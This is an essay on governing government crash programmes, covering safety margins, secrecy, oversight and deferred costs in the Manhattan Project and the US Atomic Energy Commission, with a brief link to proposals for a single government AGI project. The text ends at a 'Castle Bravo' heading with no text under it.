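# Governing government crash programmes, from the atomic bomb to artificial intelligence: safety margins, secrecy, oversight and costs

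## Government crash programmes and what it means to govern them

A crash programme is a government effort that accepts unusual cost and risk to reach a technical goal before a rival or a deadline. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, is the standard example, followed by the Apollo Moon landings. Engineers in a crash programme work in parallel on steps they would ordinarily finish one at a time, and the government pays for extra people, duplicate designs and some work that turns out to be useless. Governing such a programme means making enforceable decisions about how much risk it may take, what it may keep secret, who may inspect it and who bears its costs.

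A large budget alone does not make a crash programme, although politicians often use the term as if it did. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) listed calls for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements, and traced the rise of the phrase in American books to the years after the Soviet Union fell. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compared energy research with both earlier programmes for members of the US Congress who wanted concentrated spending on it.

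The comparison now extends to artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The term refers to a level of ability rather than a particular design, so people can disagree about whether a given system has reached it. A frontier developer is an organisation, private or state-run, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Which organisations qualify changes as models improve. Some writers have proposed a single AGI project, which would merge a country's or an alliance's most advanced AI development into one body under government control. Whether such a body would repeat the troubles of earlier crash programmes depends on what those troubles were and what caused them.

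### A rival, a deadline and a political stake

Three pressures drive a crash programme: a rival, a deadline, and political leaders who have staked their standing on success. Fear of a rival makes every delay look dangerous, and the people who feel it can seldom measure how far the rival has got. The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb, although Germany, as Wellerstein points out, never committed the resources that a production programme needed. A deadline is easier to measure, since managers know exactly how many days are left. Once a leader has publicly committed to success, a postponement that engineers would regard as routine becomes an admission of failure.

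The pressures often come together, but a deadline and a political stake can do harm even without a rival. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in February 2003, found a case of this at NASA. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The plan scheduled the launch of Node 2, a station module, for 19 February 2004. The date was only a by-product of rearranging flights to save money, and managers at first considered it realistic and assumed they could move it if necessary. But it became a firm deadline, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. One employee told the Board that it "just seemed like an arbitrary date".

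Several senior NASA managers denied applying undue pressure to meet the date. Workers in the shuttle and station programmes described considerable pressure, and the Board judged that the weight of evidence supported the workers.

### Safety margins, and how a schedule uses them up

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions engineers expect a system to meet and those at which it fails, including the time and tests they reserve to confirm that gap. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), airliner designers start with the limit load, the largest load they expect in service. Unless another rule applies, they multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing. eCFR's *Structural Loads* shows that the rules for smaller aeroplanes still used the factor of 1.5 in August 2026.

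Suppose a wing fitting is expected to carry at most 100 kilonewtons in service. Its design load is then 150 kilonewtons, the ratio of design load to expected load is 1.5, and the margin is 50 kilonewtons. During development the aircraft gains heavier equipment, and the expected load rises to 120 kilonewtons. The ratio falls to 1.25, although nobody has changed the fitting or decided to make the aircraft less safe.

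The extra strength exists for what the designers do not know. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of a bridge that can in principle bear three times its intended load. The surplus allows for unexpectedly heavy traffic and hidden flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the ordinary load, Feynman argued, the design has failed and there was no safety factor at all, even though an official might claim a safety factor of three because two-thirds of the beam remains.

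Time set aside for tests is also a margin, and NASA cut into it while trying to meet the Node 2 date. By late 2002, problems with the shuttles and the station had used up the spare days in the schedule, and meeting the date meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. To recover days, managers had staff work through the winter holidays, approved a third shift, ran more tasks in parallel and reduced some of the testing at the Kennedy Space Center. In their monthly briefings to NASA's head, the days of margin left before Node 2 typically filled more than half of the slides. The charts showed a cut in testing as time recovered, but they did not show that it also reduced what anyone would learn about the hardware before launch.

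A programme can also keep its safety margin on paper while the rules behind it change. Feynman traced this in the certification of turbine blades in a fuel pump of the shuttle's main engine. The early rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure, a safety factor of two. NASA first applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Cracks then appeared in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The original factor would have limited use to half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Finally, officials argued that only a completely fractured blade, not a cracked one, counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Each step had a plausible argument behind it. The rule had lost its factor of two well before Feynman wrote, by which time a redesign of the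 blades seemed to have stopped the cracking.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) gave a general account of how this happens. Workers have some freedom in how they do a task. Managers press them to cut costs, and they try to reduce their own effort, so over many small adjustments their practice drifts towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no visible effect and nobody corrects it. Another department may meanwhile be relying on that same layer. Rasmussen drew on court reports about Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters, and he attributed the drift to commercial competition. But Chernobyl was a state plant in a planned economy, which suggests that pressure from above can cause the same drift. Rasmussen also doubted that wider margins were a cure, since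 people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. He put more faith in making the boundary visible to those who work near it.

### Classification, compartmentation and need-to-know

Secrecy takes away visibility. Classification is the legal restriction of information to people with a clearance. In the United States, presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed an official to classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official could identify or describe the damage. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, corresponded to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

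Governments have a legitimate reason to keep weapons information secret. A rival who obtains a working design saves years of trial and error, and an attacker who obtains a list of a plant's weak points knows where to strike. The order also barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Enforcement relied partly on challenges from authorised holders of the information, and outsiders who have never seen a document cannot argue that its classification is improper.

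According to the IT Law Wiki, access to classified information requires a finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information, so a clearance alone is not enough. Compartmentation organises a whole programme around need-to-know, limiting even cleared people to the information their own task requires. US special access programmes go further, with access rules stricter than their classification level requires. Need-to-know rules exist because curiosity and rank are poor grounds for access, and every additional reader could leak the information. Programmes use compartmentation so that one spy or careless employee can expose only one part of the work.

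Both practices reduce safety. Rasmussen found that in ordinary companies people in separate departments could not see how their decisions combined into a hazard. Compartmentation makes that ignorance mandatory. A chemist who does not know how much material the next building holds cannot warn anyone that the two buildings together are dangerous. The secrecy also does not always work. Most employees of the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, but Soviet intelligence, according to Wellerstein, still penetrated the project deeply.

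### Oversight, and which parts of it secrecy disables

Oversight is review of a programme by a body that is outside the programme's chain of command and can both obtain information and impose consequences. An adviser who sees everything but can only recommend does not meet this definition, nor does a legislature that can cut off funds but does not know what it is funding.

Democracies have several ordinary ways to govern a crash programme. The legislature appropriates money for a purpose and may refuse it or attach conditions. Its committees hold hearings at which officials must answer questions, usually in public. Auditors trace spending and compare it with results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns in its scheduling guide that cost overruns typically follow delays, and that managers tend to respond to a delay by adding resources. Inspectors general work within an agency but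 investigate independently of its managers and report to both the agency's head and the legislature. Courts hear claims from people a programme has injured and can order officials to stop. The press finds witnesses the official bodies have missed and can embarrass those bodies into acting.

Secrecy first disables the press and public hearings, because both depend on outsiders being able to learn the facts. It damages the courts nearly as much. People who do not know that a secret plant injured them will not sue, and those who do sue may find that the government withholds the evidence as a state secret. Legislative control of spending can become a formality. Wellerstein writes that President Roosevelt's discretionary funds paid for the early work on the atomic bomb, and that the few members of Congress later told about the project were there to approve further requests and keep their colleagues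 quiet. Auditors, inspectors general and closed committee sessions can still function if their members hold clearances and the programme lets them in. They are then the only outside check left, and they lose much of their power because they cannot threaten to make their findings public.

Openness does not guarantee safety either, because an overseer who examines only cost and schedule can make a programme more dangerous. In 2002 Congress and the White House were both watching NASA closely, but they wanted the space station to provide proof that the agency could keep to budgets and dates. Their scrutiny was one source of the pressure.

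### Deferred cost and four questions

A deferred cost is a harm or expense that a programme causes but leaves out of its budget, so that it falls later or on others. An overrun is different because the government pays it at the time, as it did when the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion against an early guess of $400 million. If a weapons plant pours liquid waste into an unlined trench, its accounts show only the price of digging. Decades later, other agencies and nearby families pay for the clean-up, the spoiled wells and the medical care. Some deferred costs are harms that nobody is ever billed for. Wellerstein argues that haste and secrecy left the United States without a coherent policy on atomic energy when the war ended, and that it acted for years on false assumptions, including that its monopoly would last.

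Four questions test how well anyone governed a crash programme, whether open or secret:

- Who could halt the work?
- Who knew the risks?
- Who outside the programme could check?
- Who paid?

In the months before the loss of Columbia, NASA's senior managers had the authority to move the Node 2 launch date, but people lower down had come to treat it as fixed. Workers knew that the pace was dangerous, and one had doubted that people were getting enough time "to work the problems correctly". Congress and the White House had the power to check on the programme, but they were asking about money and time. Seven astronauts died on a flight that was not even going to the space station.

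### What the surviving records leave out

We can answer all four questions only for a biased sample of programmes. Historians choose well-documented programmes, and these tend to be triumphs or disasters. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency from which the Manhattan Project grew, took dozens of technologies from the laboratory to the battlefield in under five years, yet LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023) observes that the bomb project has overshadowed it. After an accident, a commission collects memoranda and testimony that nobody would otherwise have kept. A programme that kept its safety margins and finished quietly leaves budget tables, or possibly no public record if it was secret.

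Hindsight makes the bias worse. Rasmussen noted that people rarely follow work rules exactly, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke one. The same breaches were probably common in programmes that came to no harm, but no one investigated those.

A safety officer whom Feynman cited estimated how often solid-fuel rocket boosters fail by counting every earlier flight. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Nobody has a comparable list of crash programmes. The documented cases can show how a safety margin disappeared or how a programme shut out an overseer, and some show a margin that held, but they can't show how often crash programmes go wrong.

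## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The United States began building an atomic bomb because many of its scientists believed that Germany had started first. German chemists had split uranium in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists still worked in Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought the Germans might be as much as two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs could fall in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work, and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and knew what he knew. That summer the American effort moved from research towards production, and in September General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command.

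### How the German threat faded and the work went on

The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they limited their work to research. British intelligence had worked this out by the end of 1943. Its officers could account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large-scale production. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat their conclusion as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained.

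Groves had by then set up the Alsos mission, a team of intelligence officers and scientists who followed the Allied armies and seized papers, materials and people. According to HistoryNet, the team entered Strasbourg with American troops in November 1944 and found letters to and from Heisenberg among the papers of German scientists there. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the mission had captured the German scientists and their uranium.

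His caution was defensible, since an intelligence service that finds no bomb project may have looked in the wrong place. But other leaders had already changed their account of the race. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressional leaders that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told them that it *had been* in one. The target was shifting to Japan, whose scientists nobody in Washington feared, and the work did not slow. The project had no procedure for reconsidering its pace or its risks when the news about the rival improved.

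Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with the British delegation, reconsidered his own part in the project. He wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He first gave his reasons for leaving in public in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He recalled that at dinner in March 1944 Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he admitted that he might not have the general's exact words. Once Rotblat understood that the Germans had no bomb, he asked to go, and he left before Christmas.

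Security officers had compiled a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash disarmament movement, adds that he was not allowed to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that he left for purely ethical reasons is too simple. Because Rotblat could not explain his departure, other scientists with doubts could not learn whether a colleague had resigned over the same ones.

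### The question of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a group of theorists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos. Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion heated the neighbouring air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton and discussed the problem with him at Compton's lakeside holiday house in Michigan. Hans Bethe, who would head the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton and Oppenheimer thought the danger from Germany forced them to continue while they tried to quantify the risk.

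The fullest surviving analysis is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They compared the rate at which hot air would produce energy with the rate at which it would lose it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release at most 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which fast-moving fragments carry away. The fragments strike other nuclei and heat them, and some of the heat passes to the electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

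Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and in both versions they assumed that every fusion released the maximum energy.

They called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". If a volume of air produces 10 units of energy a second and loses 16, its safety factor is 1.6 and it cools. If the factor were below 1, the air would go on burning. The calculated factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

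The safety margin was far larger than the factor of 1.6 suggests, because that factor applied at a temperature tens of thousands of times higher than a bomb would produce in the air and already included the pessimistic assumptions. Aircraft designers use a similar factor, 1.5, but apply it to the load they expect. In an article reposted in 2020, Bethe argued more simply that nuclear reactions would be rarer in the material around a bomb than inside a star, and that even in the Sun, carbon would take millions of years to burn.

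The weak point of LA-602 was the lack of experiments. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded a "distant possibility" that air might burn in some more complicated way and called further work highly desirable. They were writing 13 months after the first test, so LA-602 cannot have been used to justify it, although the wartime reasoning was probably similar. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts.

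A much-quoted figure for the chance of catastrophe comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Kent also consulted Bethe through an intermediary. Bethe thought the figure far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says Bethe had earlier insisted that ignition was impossible, not merely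 improbable.

Compton never corrected Buck, however, and Kent inferred that Compton had probably said it. If so, Compton regarded a three-in-a-million chance of ending life on Earth as roughly the most that the war could justify. Multiplying that chance by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 gives nearly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Kent used the same kind of multiplication to criticise physicists who had called small risks from particle colliders safe. Bethe's confidence is not a full answer to Kent, because people can find their own mistaken calculations as convincing as correct ones.

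A few physicists judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere acceptable, and the main ones, Teller, Bethe, Oppenheimer and Compton, were all building the bomb. No known record shows that they put the question to Roosevelt, Truman or Congress. Any such risk extended to the rest of the world, which was not told about it. Some worry remained even inside the project. James Conant, a senior scientific adviser, wrote that the flash of the first test lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

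In early 1946 an outsider, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, wrote to Bethe before a planned underwater test to ask whether the sea might ignite. Bridgman studied matter at high pressure and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the argument for running even a slight risk of such a disaster very weak. The letter reached Groves, but its effect is unclear. In the early 1950s a new accelerator at Oak Ridge provided the missing measurements, which showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why anyone wanted the data.

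### Secrecy at Oak Ridge and open discussion at Los Alamos

During the war, secrecy had created a more immediate danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plants there enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enough enriched uranium in one place goes critical, meaning that each fission causes, on average, one more. Radiation from such an accident in a storeroom could kill the people nearby, though the uranium would not explode like a bomb. Groves wanted extreme compartmentation, according to the Truthout opinion essay *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*. Staff who did not know what the uranium was for had no reason to worry about how they stacked it.

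Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the story in a lecture many years later. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution, and asked whether they meant to handle the enriched product the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and were sure the plant would never hold that much together. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount go critical in solution. Feynman inspected the buildings and found a store of uranium that Segrè had missed, on the other side of a wall from one he had noticed. Before the trip, Oppenheimer had told Feynman that if the Army refused to let him explain the danger, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The officer responsible thought for a few minutes and agreed to let him explain it. Once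 the engineers understood the problem, they redesigned the plant themselves.

The conversations rest on the memory of Feynman, a practised storyteller, but the physics has independent support. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the wartime measurements at Los Alamos and estimated from the original data that a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal goes critical at about 51 kilograms. For uranium mixed with hydrogen-rich plastic, the wartime group predicted 24 to 32 kilograms, or only about 6 with a neutron-reflecting shell of beryllium oxide. Hydrogen slows neutrons in plastic just as it does in water. In June 1945 Los Alamos physicists placed 35 kilograms of enriched uranium metal in a plastic box and began to fill the surrounding tank with water. The box leaked, and the uranium went supercritical before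 the tank was full. The accident irradiated people there, though not fatally. It happened to specialists who knew the danger of water, which the Oak Ridge workers had not been warned about.

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer and his colleagues resisted compartmentation inside the laboratory, and they largely won. Scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem at a weekly colloquium. Rotblat attended both the colloquium and the laboratory's Coordinating Council, according to a Nuclear Museum biography. The Council also heard proposals for dangerous experiments. *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021) reprints the recollections of Otto Frisch, who proposed one in October 1944. He wanted to drop a piece of uranium hydride through a hole in a nearly critical assembly, which would make the assembly supercritical for a few thousandths of a second. Feynman, who was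 at the meeting, compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon, and the device became known as the Dragon.

The Council's members worked for the same director as Frisch, so they were not overseers. But people outside Frisch's group could look for a mistake before he ran the experiment, which nobody at Oak Ridge had been able to do. The scale of the project also supported Groves's side. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stressed that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. A colloquium that suited a laboratory would have been hard to extend to whole factories without telling thousands more people about the bomb.

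### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Open discussion did not protect the people who carried out the experiments. Frisch's group measured how close an assembly was to going critical by putting a neutron source inside and counting the neutrons that came out. If *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the previous generation, the assembly multiplies the source's neutrons by *M* = 1/(1 − *k*). *M* is 10 when *k* is 0.90 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The experimenters plotted 1/*M*, which equals 1 − *k* and was therefore their remaining safety margin. They extended the line to zero, where *k* reaches 1, to predict how much more material would make the assembly critical.

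A person has time to react near that point only because a small share of the neutrons emerges late. If *k* rises far enough for the immediate neutrons to sustain the reaction alone, the number of neutrons doubles in a small fraction of a second. Frisch's group nevertheless worked in the same room as its assemblies. Some assemblies shut down automatically if the neutron count passed a limit, but the group built others by hand with no safety devices. Frisch recalled that they had put the Dragon together in a few weeks because chemists were waiting to turn its uranium into metal for bombs. Its last burst, in February 1945, was larger than expected and blistered the uranium blocks, but nobody was hurt.

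On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram sphere of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into the metal. His instruments showed the reaction rising too fast, and as he pulled the last brick away it slipped and fell onto the assembly. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had received a fatal radiation dose of about 510 rem and died in September. He had been working alone at night, which Frisch said was against the rules. Frisch was speaking in 1969 and recalled that Daghlian died after about ten days, when it was more than three weeks, so his other details also need some caution.

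Louis Slotin took over the group, which gave him the authority to stop dangerous demonstrations. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) reports that he had once spent a weekend at Oak Ridge swimming in a reactor pool to repair an experiment under water. Enrico Fermi warned him that he had perhaps an even chance of surviving his work at Los Alamos. On 21 May 1946 Slotin was himself showing colleagues how the same plutonium core behaved as he lowered a beryllium shell over it, holding the shell open with the blade of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin pulled it off at once, but he had received more than 1,000 rem and died nine days later.

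Hutchinson and colleagues argue that these accidents should not be dismissed as carelessness, because the experiments were new and thousands of troops were dying every day in 1945. That defence applies better to the Dragon and the leaking box than to the two deaths. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months later, when no deadline required anyone to hold a reflector by hand.

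After Slotin died, Los Alamos moved critical experiments to a separate site and ran them by remote control. It allowed exceptions only when an assembly could not go critical unless several improbable and independent failures happened together. Each assembly needed two independent safety devices, and staff had to follow written procedures. Hutchinson and colleagues count only one later fatal critical experiment in the United States. The laboratory could have adopted most of these precautions earlier with some delay to its work.

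### Fallout at the Trinity test

At the Trinity test in July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, the people at risk were mostly outside the project. In May the planners had rehearsed the test with about 100 tons of ordinary explosive containing radioactive material, to see how the material would spread. They gave serious attention to fallout, the radioactive dust that settles from a bomb's cloud, only after the rehearsal, when two Los Alamos scientists warned about its likely path. Colonel Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, sent monitors with radiation meters into the surrounding country, and the Army kept soldiers with trucks ready to evacuate residents. The plan also depended on dry weather, since rain could bring the dust down on a small area.

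Groves wanted a result for President Truman, who was about to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam. On the night of the test there were thunderstorms over the site. Groves and Oppenheimer kept to the rule about rain with only a short delay, postponing the shot from 4.00 to 5.30 in the morning, when the rain had stopped.

Some of the scientists risked their own safety at the Trinity test. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes Robert Serber watching the tower without eye protection. The chemist George Kistiakowsky stood in the open five miles away because he expected a yield of about 1 kiloton. The measured yield was 18.6 kilotons. He had ignored the official estimates, but his error shows how wrong an expert could be about a bomb he had helped to build.

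The heaviest fallout on inhabited land came down roughly 20 miles to the north-east. Monitors there found a family living in a canyon that the planners had thought was empty. Warren and his staff decided against evacuating anyone, and the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days after the test, Warren wrote to Groves that the dust had been a serious hazard and that any future test of this size needed a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The project had learned from his monitoring that the safety margin was too small, but it did not tell the residents. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) cites both the test director's classified report of 1945 and the unclassified version, dated May 1976. People downwind waited decades for compensation, as did the families of hospital patients whom project doctors had injected with plutonium.

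### Hidden money and limited consent

Roosevelt's discretionary funds had paid for the early research, but they could not pay for factories. The War Department included the money for the factories in its ordinary requests to Congress, under headings such as engineering work and speeding up production. Members approved the totals without knowing that they included money for the bomb.

Harry Truman chaired a Senate committee that looked for waste in war contracts. In June 1943 its investigators asked about a large plant under construction near Pasco, Washington, where the project was to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned Truman and told him that the plant was part of a very important secret development, and that he was one of only two or three men in the world who knew about it. Truman answered, "that's all I want to hear". In March 1944 Truman tried again to send inspectors, and Stimson refused.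 The committee could obtain information from almost any other war plant and embarrass its managers in public, but it gave way here because it trusted Stimson's word. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

Stimson went to Congress when he needed more money. In February 1944 he and two colleagues briefed the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, and the leaders of both parties in the House, and in June they briefed leaders of the Senate. They explained that the project was trying to build an atomic bomb and described what it would need, and the leaders agreed to get the money approved without a debate. In the spring of 1945 a few members of the House Appropriations Committee toured Oak Ridge.

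In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance yet of a weapon. He predicted relentless investigation if the project failed and proposed that outside scientists review it, but nothing came of the proposal. The project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, more than four-fifths of it on the plants at Oak Ridge and in Washington State and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos.

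The secrecy was reasonable in that the country was at war, an open debate would have told Germany and Japan what to look for, and elected leaders of both parties, who could have refused the money, had agreed to keep quiet. But when Stimson asked them to fund the weapon, there is no sign that he told them about fallout or the storage of uranium at Oak Ridge, and they could not have asked an independent scientist about either.

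Groves also expected to answer for the project later, so he had his staff document decisions and spending, and he commissioned a long internal history. Managers of secret programmes do not always leave such records for future investigators. A War Department official who reviewed the project reportedly joked that nobody would investigate it if it worked, and that if it failed nobody would investigate anything else. The bomb worked, and Congress never held the inquiry Groves had prepared for. At the end of 1946 he handed the plants and laboratories to a civilian commission, under a new law that kept atomic information secret in peacetime.

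## The US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the bomb under civilian control and created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president chose with the Senate's consent. The War Department had wanted a bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military and left the president little power to remove the people in charge. President Truman at first backed that bill but then privately withdrew his support, and the US Congress passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon.

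The armed forces kept some influence. The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee considered military, and the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take a disagreement to the president. The president also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year. Otherwise the commission had a monopoly, owning all the country's fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon.

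### Information that is secret from the start

The Act also created a new kind of secret, Restricted Data, which covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, and it stays secret until the government releases it. Read literally, the definition covers even part of a bomb design that a physicist works out at home from library books. A person who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. Someone who had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the country could get ten years.

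The argument for the rule is that a dangerous discovery might otherwise spread before any official had heard of it. But the definition also covered much of what an outsider would need to judge whether a plutonium plant was safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the 1946 Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls.

Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses and let private companies own reactors under licences from the commission. The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) shows that it still covered weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power, except for information the government had declassified or removed from the category. The 1946 Act had barred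 any exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until international safeguards existed, but the amended text in the CIA's excerpts allowed exchanges under set conditions. The 1954 Act also gave rise to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of weapons and is still classified despite its name.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

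Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each house belonging to the same party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. If the House and Senate passed different versions of one of its bills, its members settled the differences.

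Congress gave the Joint Committee more power over time. In 1951 it required the commission to put any plan to share secret data with another country before the committee for 30 days, which gave members time to block it. Later laws extended this legislative veto to other decisions. The 1954 Act required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about its atomic work and any other agency to answer the committee's requests. During the war, Truman's Senate committee had left the plutonium plant alone because Stimson asked it to, but the Joint Committee could insist on seeing the papers. Other members of Congress still lacked that access. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

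The case for calling the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the strongest overseer Congress has had rests on episodes such as its dispute with Lewis Strauss and the confirmation of his successor, John McCone, in 1958. Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953, had withheld information from the committee on the ground that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Its members demanded the information and made his position difficult by fighting him for years, and he declined another term. Before they would confirm McCone, they held public and closed hearings and obtained assurances that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

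Other observers saw the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a partner of the commission that promoted the programmes it was meant to check, and their best example is the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers could see no valid military use for bombs of tens of megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT). From late 1949 the Joint Committee pressed a cautious commission to expand its programmes. One observer, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, credits the Joint Committee with the decision to develop the weapon, although Truman formally made it.

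The second reading explains more. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, found its essence in a "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more nuclear technology. Even the McCone episode fits, because once in office he joined the committee in developing programmes that went against the president's budget policy. The committee had enough power to slow the commission down but seldom wanted to, and nobody else in Congress had enough information to argue for doing so.

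### A producer that set its own safety rules

The commission had a similar internal conflict. The 1946 Act required it both to make fissionable material and bombs and to set the standards that protected people from them. Its own employees checked whether its contractors followed its rules. After 1954 it licensed private reactors while encouraging companies to build them.

A stricter radiation limit could raise the cost of a reactor or force a change in a weapons test, so each safety decision affected the commission's other work. This mattered even if officials were honest, because when the evidence was unclear, people who needed the test or the reactor decided how much doubt to accept. The arrangement had a practical defence in 1946, when nearly everyone who understood the hazards already worked for the government's atomic programme and a separate regulator would have struggled to find staff.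 That defence weakened as more people learned the subject.

### Castle Bravo

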